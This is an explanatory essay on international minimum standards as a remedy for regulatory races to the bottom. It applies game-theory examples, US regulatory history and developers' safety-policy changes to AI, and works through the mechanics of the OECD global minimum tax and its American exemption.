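# International minimum standards as a remedy for races to the bottom in AI

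## What is a regulatory race to the bottom, and how could a minimum standard stop it?

An international minimum standard is a level of regulation that a group of governments agree not to go below. Governments have agreed on such standards for the taxes multinational companies pay, the funds banks hold against losses, and the safety of ships. They often feared a race to the bottom, in which each country loosens its rules to win business from the others and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In an April 2021 speech, Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, used the phrase to describe thirty years of falling corporate tax rates. Cobham (2021) welcomed the speech as a turning point in *US Treasury Secretary Yellen confirms*.

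The same fear now applies to artificial intelligence. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), warned that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a country with fewer restrictions. An agreed minimum standard is one possible remedy. The theory behind it is older than AI, and economists and lawyers developed much of it in debates about company charters and factory pollution in American states.

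### Races, floors and their neighbours

Regulatory competition is governments' use of their rules to attract or keep firms, and it can push standards down or up. "Race to the bottom" is a narrower term. Swire (1996) pointed out in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* that it combines the claim that competition makes rules laxer with the claim that the laxer rules are worse. People can accept the first claim and deny the second, as they did in the oldest example.

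American company law is one example. Each state issues corporate charters and must recognise those of other states, so a firm can choose the state whose rules it prefers and still do business anywhere in the country. Genschel and Plümper (1997), in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation*, attribute the loosening of rules that followed to this duty of recognition. Delaware won the competition for charters. Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1933 that the race was one "not of diligence but of laxity", and the law professor William Cary called in 1974 for a federal minimum standard. Ralph Winter, another law professor, agreed with Cary that the rules had become more lenient but thought this served shareholders better.

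A floor is an agreed level that participants may exceed but not go below. Full harmonisation gives everyone the same rule, so participants may not be stricter either. Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rule and admits firms or products that satisfy their home country's rule. Delaware shows the danger of mutual recognition without a floor, since the most lenient state can set the terms for all. Marwala's proposal for AI combines mutual recognition with a floor. Governments would recognise one another's safety certificates, but only for systems that meet a shared core standard.

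### Why each state goes lax, and what a penalty changes

In a simple model, two states each choose strict or lax rules for an industry. If both are strict, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are lax, each gets 2. If only one is lax, it draws the industry away from the other and gets 4, while the strict state gets 1. The table gives one state's payoffs, first without a penalty and then with a penalty of 1.5 for being lax.

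| This state's choice | Other state is strict | Other state is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Lax, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Lax, penalty certain | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Lax, penalty only from a strict state | 2.5 | 2 |

Without a penalty, a state does better by being lax whatever the other state does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if the other is lax. The other state faces the same choice, so both go lax and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help, and neither would goodwill on one side only, because a state that stays strict alone gets the worst payoff.

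A state gains exactly 1 by choosing lax rules over strict ones, whatever the other state does. If laxity carries a penalty that is certain to be imposed and greater than 1, strict rules become the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 1.5, a state gets 3 from strict rules and 2.5 from lax ones if the other state is strict, and 1 and 0.5 if the other is lax. Neither state needs to trust the other, because strict rules are better for it either way.

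However, no world government exists to guarantee a penalty. Usually only countries that keep the standard themselves will punish those that do not, and the last row of the table shows the result. A state still does better by being strict if the other state is strict (3 against 2.5), but it does better by being lax if the other is lax (2 against 1), because the other will not punish it. The game now has two stable outcomes, both strict and both lax, since neither state can gain by changing course alone. Both states prefer the strict outcome, but two states that start out lax will stay lax.

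With more states, a standard works only if enough of them adopt it. Suppose laxity is still worth 1, and each strict state reduces that by a quarter for every lax state, perhaps by closing part of its market. Three strict states impose a total loss of 0.75, so a state still gains by being lax. Five impose a loss of 1.25, so it no longer does. Once membership passes that critical mass, the remaining states have reason to join voluntarily, but until then the existing members have reason to leave.

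Existing treaties have used both trade threats and minimum participation requirements. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members, according to *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy. Brumme and Rübbelke, in *Minimum participation requirements and the role of co-benefits in international climate policy*, list the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement among the treaties that required a minimum number of participants. With such a requirement, the first countries to sign don't have to follow strict rules alone.

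The arithmetic above assumes that the reward for laxity stays at 1 however many states are strict. Often the reward changes as more states become strict, and Genschel and Plümper use this to explain why cooperation succeeds or fails. In their account, the outcome depends on how small a group can be and still do at least as well by cooperating alone as it would if nobody cooperated, and on whether each new member makes staying out less attractive or more. Bank capital rules passed both tests, since no international bank could leave New York, London and Tokyo at once, while a common European tax on interest failed both.

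The European Commission proposed that tax in February 1989, at 15 percent. Luxembourg, which had no such tax, objected, as did Britain. Germany had introduced its own version in January but scrapped it in April, after savers had moved record sums abroad. Finance ministers dropped the plan in May. Early the next year, Belgium cut its rate from 25 to 10 percent to stop money moving to Luxembourg, which official estimates said would cost 0.9 percent of GDP in the first year. A tax haven earns little when there are many others but can earn a great deal when it is the only one left, so every country that joined the tax would have increased the reward for staying out. A minimum standard in that kind of industry therefore needs a penalty for staying out that grows faster than the reward.

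### Competition for firms and harm that crosses borders

Governments have two reasons to want a minimum standard, and they are easy to confuse. One is the competition just described. The other is that a country's lax rules may hurt people who live elsewhere, which can happen without any such competition. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) gives the example of a state that keeps its own air very clean but encourages factories to build tall chimneys near its downwind border. People in the neighbouring state breathe the smoke, even though neither state is undercutting the other's standards.

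A minimum standard that targets the wrong problem can make things worse. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required every state to reach a minimum air quality within its own borders. At least fifteen states wrote plans that let plants comply by building taller chimneys instead of emitting less. The country had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The law also had provisions against pollution from other states, but Revesz found them nearly useless in practice. In one case, Kentucky complained unsuccessfully about an Indiana plant just over the border that emitted 6 pounds of sulphur dioxide per unit of heat with no controls, while a Kentucky utility had spent $138 million to get its own emissions down to 1.2 pounds.

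The design of a minimum standard should depend on the problem it is meant to solve. To stop countries competing for firms by weakening their rules, it has to cover the rules that influence where firms locate, and bind the countries they could plausibly move to. A country without a suitable workforce or power supply can stay outside without much harm. To prevent cross-border harm, the standard has to limit the harm that reaches other countries, and bind every country from which serious harm could come, including those no firm would move to for their rules. Advanced AI plausibly raises both problems, since a developer can relocate and the misuse of its model can do damage anywhere. A standard that only equalised paperwork would stop the undercutting without reducing the danger.

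### The case for letting governments compete

The numbers in the two-state example are assumptions, and critics of minimum standards begin by disputing them. If both states were better off with lax rules, the same slide would be an improvement. The classic argument for competition between governments starts from the problem that a central government struggles to learn how much to provide, because voters have an incentive to understate what public services are worth to them in the hope that others will pay. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people reveal their preferences by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends on them, while another picks a town with a golf course. Each household comes closer to what it wants when there are more communities and they differ more, so a rule that made communities alike would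 take that choice away.

Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and live on dividends, so jobs do not tie them down. He also assumed that each community has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that no community's services help or harm another's residents. He conceded that large spillovers between communities may call for "some form of integration". Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version of the theory holds only under very special assumptions that make public goods nearly private. When he relaxed them, a stable and efficient outcome might not exist.

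Revesz applies the argument to firms. A state that admits a factory is in effect selling the right to locate there, and he asks why competition between states should be harmful when competition between other sellers is good. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which states compete for investment through taxes and pollution limits. Investment raises wages, and pollution lowers the quality of life. Each state tightens its limit until the wages its residents would lose from tightening it further equal the value they place on the extra clean air. In the model, that limit is also the best one for the country as a whole. Under other assumptions, competition can make rules too lax, but it can equally make them too strict, in which case the remedy would be a maximum standard.

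His second objection applies even if the race is real. If states cannot compete on pollution rules, he argues, they will compete on worker safety, and if worker safety rules are fixed too, on consumer law or taxes. This is a serious objection, but it does not rule out every minimum standard. A government that accepted a minimum for AI testing could still bid for developers with tax breaks or cheap electricity, and that trade would be worthwhile if lax testing threatened a much larger loss than the forgone revenue.

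Swire replies that the Oates and Schwab model leaves out most of what goes wrong. The model assumes that officials can measure every cost and benefit, that pollution never leaves the state, and that governments do what citizens want even when industry lobbies harder than the public. None of these assumptions is safe for AI, where the most serious harms are hard to price and can cross borders.

Another argument for regulatory competition is that when nobody knows which rule works, having several in force lets governments compare results and keeps mistakes local. Harmonisation removes this benefit, but a minimum standard preserves some of it. Swire notes that under federal minimum standards, states such as California remain free to experiment with stricter rules. A minimum standard does prevent experiments with looser rules, some of which might have shown that a costly requirement did no good.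 That is a fair reason for the standard to specify results where possible and leave the method open.

Minimum standards may also address a problem that rarely occurs. A race requires firms to move because of differences in regulation and governments to write their rules with those moves in mind. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking, and concluded that both conditions rarely hold. Holzinger and Knill (2004) suggest that races might be hard to find because international cooperation has already stopped them. Both can be right, and the question has to be settled with evidence from each industry.

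### When competition raises standards

Competition can also make rules stricter. The political scientist David Vogel, in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, called this the California effect. Swire describes three ways it works. First, producers who want to sell in a large, strict market must meet its standard, and once they have paid to do so, they mind less if their home government adopts it too. Second, domestic firms may lobby for strict rules that their foreign rivals find harder to meet. Finally, once someone has met the standard at a reasonable cost, others can no longer claim it is impossible.

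Vogel's main case is car exhaust. In 1970 Congress let California set tougher limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 it raised the national standard to California's level. In 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would adopt California's newer, stricter limits. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with the same pattern among developing countries that export cars and parts to markets with stricter standards.

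There is less evidence for a California effect outside the car industry. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what industries in American states spent on cutting all kinds of pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of ten essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports some movement towards stricter rules, but also continued differences between countries.

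Swire argues that the California effect is limited because it works for products but not for the processes used to make them. California can test any car sold in the state, but it cannot easily police a smokestack in Nevada, and both American constitutional law and world trade rules restrict its power to exclude goods because of how they were made. Much of what a government might require of an AI developer, such as securing a model against theft during training, is closer to regulating a process than a product. A large, strict market may therefore do less for AI safety than it did for car emissions.

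### What any floor needs

A minimum standard needs to be measurable. If the parties cannot tell strict regulation from lax regulation, they have no basis for rewarding or punishing one another, and each can claim to comply while undercutting the rest.

A minimum standard also needs a way to verify compliance. Even if Nevada and California agree on an emissions limit, California can't inspect a Nevada smokestack without permission to enter.

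The expected penalty for non-compliance must then exceed the gain from it. In the two-state example, a penalty above 1 is enough if detection is certain, but if inspectors catch half the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites research on climate agreements which found that countries need incentives not just to comply but also to join with deep commitments and to remain.

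Lastly, someone must have a reason to impose that penalty. A state that punishes another loses trade or provokes a dispute, so each strict state would rather leave enforcement to others. The minimum standards most likely to succeed assign enforcement to a party that benefits from it, such as a treasury that is allowed to collect the tax a haven has waived, or a port state protecting its own coast from oil spills.

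## Is there a race to the bottom in AI safety rules?

A minimum standard for AI is worth negotiating only if competition is weakening safety rules. Governments might loosen their rules to attract or keep AI developers. Developers might also cut their own precautions to keep up with one another, which can happen even within one country under the same laws. People call both a race to the bottom, but a standard designed to stop one would not necessarily stop the other.

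### What would count as evidence

In a race between governments, a government loosens, delays or drops a safety rule because it fears losing developers to another country. That fear is better founded if developers do move when rules differ. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that in other industries, governments rarely weaken rules for this reason and firms rarely move when rules differ, so there is no reason to assume either in AI.

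In a race between developers, a company drops a precaution that it would have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. A company might also drop a test because the results are useless, so whether a dropped precaution is part of a race depends on the company's reasons.

Governments can also loosen rules to help their own developers beat a foreign rival's, without trying to attract business. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Politicians decide that safety oversight can wait until their developers are ahead. Because they fear being overtaken, they may do this even if none of their country's firms could leave.

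### Governments' fear of losing developers

Developers have warned governments that strict rules will drive them away, and Abiri collects several examples. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development to places with little oversight. The next month it told the British government that companies choose where to train models partly by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if the rules there became too strict.

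These warnings are weak evidence because a company that wants lighter rules gains from threatening to leave even if it would stay. Some have little to do with safety. OpenAI's British submission was about copyright, and Anthropic was asking for more electricity when it warned in March 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". A threat to leave the EU could mean withdrawing a product rather than moving a laboratory. Marwala's article for United Nations University names no developer that has moved to avoid safety audits.

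Some governments have nonetheless loosened or delayed AI rules with competition in mind. Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, arguing that its requirements threatened American technological leadership. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement that had been in its 2023 draft rules for generative AI. Britain delayed an AI bill amid worries that it would scare off investment. Only the British decision looks much like an attempt to compete for firms. American and Chinese officials talked mainly about beating foreign rivals, and Abiri cautions that outsiders can only infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. China's remaining rules were not especially light, since regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed it.

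The most prominent recent case is the European Union's AI Act. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts or toys. The official reason, given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers maintained that the changes would not reduce protection.

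Politicians also cited competitiveness as a reason for the law. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the member governments, welcomed "a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* also tied the law to Europe's competitiveness. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer it through the European Parliament, presented it as a way to keep technology companies building and staying in Europe, ComplexDiscovery reported.

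Both explanations are probably true. Firms struggle to obey a law whose technical standards don't exist yet, so there might have been some delay anyway. But Kokalari's remark is direct evidence that a lawmaker was thinking about relocation.

However, the delay is poor evidence about rules for the most capable models. It applies to uses of AI such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models, which include large language models, stayed in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The law that introduced the delay also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it cut firms' grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three.

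American states have meanwhile become stricter. Anthropic (2026), in a post about its own safety policy, lists California and New York among the governments that now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The two states passed these laws although OpenAI had argued that state rules could hurt American competitiveness. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. California's decision is hard to reconcile with a race between governments, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and few places would lose more if they left. It is only weak evidence against such a race, though, because publishing a plan is a small burden for a large developer.

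### Do rules move AI firms?

There are reasons to expect firms to stay in Europe even if the AI Act makes business there less profitable. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that capital would flow elsewhere only until the extra competition lowered profits there too. The Act might also make established firms' profits in Europe more secure by keeping new rivals out. The paper predicts a bigger response if rules cover research itself, whether or not anyone sells the result, because research would then probably leave the EU. A standard for frontier developers would have to cover some of that research.

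The closest precedent whose effects have been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts monthly venture capital deals from 2014 to 2020. American investors' monthly deals fell from around 80 to 50 in EU ventures and rose from 200 to about 350 in American ones. This is consistent with privacy rules driving money away from Europe. But European investors also made fewer deals in American ventures after the law took effect, and Europe becoming less attractive to investors would not explain that.

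Share prices offer some evidence against a race to the bottom. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study, examined share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Firms with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns, apparently because investors valued their experience with European regulation. If investors had expected the Act to drive AI business out of Europe, those firms should have done worse. However, share prices reflect what investors expect, not whether firms relocate, and the proposal came more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

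Other comparisons of Europe before and after the proposal give mixed results. AI startup formation in the EU fell relative to the United States, but approvals and patents for AI medical products showed no lasting change. The startup comparison runs to 2023, so it includes the start of the American-led boom that followed ChatGPT.

Investment totals are unreliable evidence of a race to the bottom. Very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so a few financing rounds can look like a national trend. The same study found that IT infrastructure received 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28 percent when it counted EU members alone.

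None of these studies isolates the effect of safety rules on where frontier developers train their models. There are few such developers and the rules that bind them are new, so a convincing statistical test may not be possible yet.

Chips, power, capital and talent appear to matter more. Abiri reports that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. OpenAI has estimated that a single five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. AI now receives nearly half of the world's venture capital. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends ways to strengthen Europe's capital base. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and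 rigid labour markets. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British startup network, 43 percent of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but in its evidence the group emphasised shortages of skilled staff and growth capital.

Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the evidence comes from other industries. For example, British financial startups that completed tests under their regulator's supervision received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. But firms that can complete such tests may have been better to begin with. The safer conclusion is that loose rules alone do not make a country attractive to frontier developers.

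### Developers' fear of being overtaken

The evidence for a race between developers is more direct, because one of them has described it. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level.

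Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

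This is the position of the lone strict state in the two-state example. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed its policy because it expected rivals to be careless.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. The company also wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Even without rivals, Anthropic would have had trouble meeting that requirement, although it could have paused more easily until it did.

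Anthropic's new safety promises depend explicitly on what its competitors do. They appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, and apply to models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then.

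Anthropic says it would accept demanding rules if they also bound its rivals, and it asks countries to harmonise their rules "to avoid a race to the bottom". A company with these preferences resembles a state that only strict neighbours would penalise for lax rules, since each will be strict if the others are.

A company that wanted looser rules for commercial reasons would also have an incentive to blame its competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. They ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. One company's retreat can therefore lead others to retreat, even if its rivals did nothing to cause it.

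Anthropic may not be unusual. The Business Times opinion column *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Even if the claim is correct, the moves alone don't show why the companies made them.

Competition has also spread precautions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies introduced similar filters against bioweapons. Anthropic has promised to maintain the safeguards it activated in May 2025, which it could do without much cost to its business. Companies seem to keep inexpensive precautions despite competition, but Anthropic gave up a promise that could have become very expensive.

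Developers' calls for rules fit this pattern. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on how industry and government could together pace frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea. A company that would lose too much by being cautious alone has good reason to want its rivals bound too, while one that planned to shop around for lax rules would have little reason to ask for strict ones. These calls don't prove good faith, though, because a company may also hope that the rules will burden smaller competitors more.

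### Whom a minimum standard should bind

There is better evidence for a race between developers than for one between governments trying to keep firms, though much of it is one company's explanation of its own decisions. European politicians have mentioned the risk of losing firms, but the duties they postponed were not the ones for frontier models, and no study shows a frontier developer moving to escape safety rules. Governments' fear of being overtaken by a foreign rival is better documented than their fear of losing firms, and it doesn't depend on any firm moving.

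A minimum standard should put specific duties on developers, because if it only required each government to have an AI law, companies could keep competing over whatever the law left out. It also has to cover the countries where the leading developers already work, above all the United States and China, before countries that might attract them later.

Regulatory havens could become important later. Current rules for frontier developers mostly require them to publish plans and reports, which is hardly worth moving a data centre to avoid. A standard that could delay a valuable model for months would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, and a country with spare electricity and money could then offer to host them.

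## How does the global minimum tax reach countries that do not adopt it?

The European tax on interest failed in 1989 because savers could avoid it by moving their money to a country that stayed out. The global minimum tax on large companies prevents this kind of avoidance. If a multinational pays less than the minimum in one country, other countries where it has a parent company or operations can collect the difference. A low-tax country can refuse to take part, but its low rate then saves these companies little or nothing.

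The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, ran the negotiations over the global minimum tax. More than 135 countries and territories agreed to the plan in October 2021, and the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains model rules for them to copy into national law. The plan sets a minimum rate of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in at least two of the previous four years.

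No country has to adopt the rules. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*, which lists the national laws that conform to the model, confirms that "there is no requirement for a jurisdiction to introduce such rules". Members that don't adopt them have agreed only to let other members apply them. A government that passes no law is therefore not breaking a commitment, so the minimum has to work through companies.

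### The order in which countries may charge

A group first calculates its effective tax rate in each country by dividing the tax on its profits there by those profits. A worldwide average would make a much weaker floor, because a group could offset a 2 percent rate in a tax haven with a 30 percent rate in Germany. To reflect real activity, the group may then exclude profit equal to 5 percent of its payroll in the country plus 5 percent of the value of its buildings, machines and other tangible assets there, with more generous allowances during a transition period. The top-up tax is the remaining profit multiplied by the gap between the effective rate and 15 percent.

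Three rules determine who may collect it, in this order:

1. The low-tax country can collect it through its own qualified domestic minimum top-up tax (QDMTT).
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can charge the parent under the income inclusion rule (IIR). If the ultimate parent's country has no such rule, the right passes to a country that has the rule and is home to a holding company further down the chain of ownership.
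3. Other countries where the group operates can collect whatever is left under the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR), usually by refusing tax deductions that they would otherwise allow.

Most of this order follows from the formulas, so no committee has to decide who taxes first in each case. The top-up calculation subtracts anything the low-tax country has charged through its domestic top-up tax, and the undertaxed profits rule covers only what parent countries have not charged. Governments do have to agree on which national laws are "qualified", meaning close enough to the model rules for other countries to defer to them.

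### Who collects the money

Suppose a subsidiary earns a profit of 100 in a low-tax country and pays 5 in tax, an effective rate of 5 percent. Its payroll and tangible assets there add up to 200, so it can exclude 10 of its profit. Under the model rules, the top-up tax is then (15% − 5%) × (100 − 10) = 9. The total tax is 14, not 15, because the excluded 10 is still taxed at only 5 percent.

The table shows who receives the money as each country in turn declines to charge.

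| Who charges the top-up | Low-tax country gets | Parent's country gets | Other countries get | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tax country | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Parent's country | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Other countries | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When other countries collect the 9, they divide it by a formula that gives equal weight to employees and tangible assets. Suppose only Germany and Japan apply the undertaxed profits rule to this group. The group has 400 employees in the two countries, 300 of them in Germany, and its tangible assets there are split equally. Germany's share is half of 75 percent plus half of 50 percent, or 62.5 percent, so it collects about 5.6 and Japan about 3.4. If Japan repealed its rule, the formula would no longer count the group's staff and assets in Japan, and Germany would collect the full 9.

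If one country withdraws, the others therefore collect more tax and the company gains nothing. In principle, a single country with the rule could collect the whole amount, although this may take more than one year. A country can only deny deductions that the group's local companies have, and if these are too small to raise the full tax in one year, the balance carries forward.

### Why a low-tax country would rather collect it

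The company pays 14 whether the low-tax country or the parent company's country charges the top-up. The low-tax country collects 14 if it charges the top-up itself, but only 5 if it doesn't. Declining to charge it therefore gives 9 to the parent company's country without lowering the company's tax.

Countries gained by staying out of the tax on interest, but a country that stays out of the global minimum tax loses revenue as soon as one other country with a claim on the multinational group applies the rules. The enforcing country has a reason to act because it keeps the tax it collects. A similar order of enforcement for AI safety duties would need some other reward, because a country that steps in when a developer has skipped a safety test doesn't collect revenue from the skipped test.

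The low-tax country has the first claim to the top-up tax. The OECD's *Pillar Two Model Rules in a Nutshell* describes the domestic top-up as "preserving a jurisdiction's primary right of taxation over its own income". If parent countries had the first claim instead, low-tax countries would gain nothing from the arrangement and would have good reason to oppose it.

### Adoption and revenue

By October 2024, 45 countries and territories had passed or introduced laws to apply the minimum, according to Regfollower, a tax news service. CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026) reported that more than 65 had begun to implement the deal by January 2026. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), from a network of professional advisers, counted more than 60 that had implemented it by August. Each total depends on which stage of adoption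 the source counts.

Many places known for low taxes now have minimum tax laws that the OECD recognises. Orbitax's *OECD Updates Central Record of Legislation with Transitional Qualified Status* lists Barbados, Guernsey, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Switzerland among those with recognised laws in March 2025. Gibraltar, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined them in August 2025, Regfollower reported. In May 2026 the OECD recognised domestic top-up taxes in the Bahamas, which had long had no corporate income tax, and in Kenya, Kuwait and Oman, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Pressure from larger countries may have contributed, but one would expect governments to make this choice when other countries would otherwise collect the money.

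Revenue has been less impressive. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated that a 15 percent minimum would have raised about $270 billion that year without loopholes, and about $136 billion with the loopholes negotiators had allowed (Fortune, 2023). The OECD has since estimated that the tax raised €79–109 billion (roughly $91–126 billion) in 2024. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) calls this about a third of an earlier expectation and argues that the costs are large relative to such modest revenue. Michel opposes the tax and writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

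The forecasts can fairly be criticized for the shortfall, but revenue is an imperfect measure of how well a minimum standard works. If companies stopped moving profits to havens, the top-up would raise very little, although ordinary corporate taxes elsewhere should raise more. The 2024 figure is also a poor guide to later years, because the undertaxed profits rule started only in 2025 and American groups were still fully subject to the other rules in 2024. In July 2026, the OECD released new estimates that account for the American exemption, along with a first study of how multinationals responded (OECD, 2026).

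### The American threat and the exemption

The United States agreed to the plan under Joe Biden, but Congress never adopted the rules. The country already had its own minimum tax on the foreign profits of American companies, and the 2021 model rules included a promise to consider how that tax could coexist with the new system. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump declared that the global deal had "no force or effect in the United States", as the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) recounts.

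The undertaxed profits rule was the most sensitive part because it could reach profits earned inside the United States. If American tax credits cut a group's effective rate at home to 12 percent, countries such as Germany could charge the missing 3 percentage points, less the exclusion for real activity. In Washington's view, foreign governments would be undoing a tax break Congress had chosen to give. The OECD had already put off this dispute once by delaying until at least 2026 a provision letting foreign countries impose additional taxes, Fortune reported in 2023.

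Republicans in Congress then proposed section 899 as part of a tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair, including countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule. British businesses worried that they would have to pay substantial additional tax, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies* (2025).

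The other members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, conceded before the proposal became law. In a statement on 28 June, the G7 (2025) accepted a "side-by-side" system that would exclude American-parented groups from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on both domestic and foreign profits. It called the removal of section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". Mondaq's *G7 and US Treasury announce agreement on Pillar Two and Section 899* (2025) reported that the Senate dropped the section from its version of the bill.

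The United States thus secured a permanent exemption largely by withdrawing a threat. In the two-state model, strict countries punish a lax one, but here a country outside the system threatened to punish the countries enforcing it. A similar threat from the Bahamas would have had no effect, but the American threat meant that European governments had to weigh the revenue from their share of the top-up tax on American groups against the harm to their own companies and investors.

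The wider OECD group of 147 countries and territories accepted the arrangement on 5 January 2026. The exemption is formally open to any country that meets its conditions. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), these include a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent, comprehensive taxation of foreign income, and a credit for companies for the domestic top-up taxes they pay in other countries. The United States was the only country on the list of qualifying countries when the OECD published it. The exemption began with the 2026 tax year, and American groups remain subject to the minimum tax rules for 2024 and 2025, as EY notes.

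The American objection left domestic top-up taxes in place, and they still apply to every large multinational, wherever its parent is based. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes them as "a primary mechanism" for protecting local tax bases, particularly in developing countries.

### The same subsidiary with an American parent

The subsidiary that earns 100 and pays 5 might instead have an American parent. If the low-tax country has a domestic top-up, it still collects 9, and the total is still 14. The American tax on foreign subsidiaries' income is about 14 percent, according to Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. After credit for the 14 already paid abroad, the American tax adds little or nothing.

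If the low-tax country has no domestic top-up, neither the income inclusion rule nor the undertaxed profits rule can make up the shortfall any longer, and only the American tax is left. For this subsidiary alone, that tax would be at most about 9 (14 minus 5), so the total could still approach 14.

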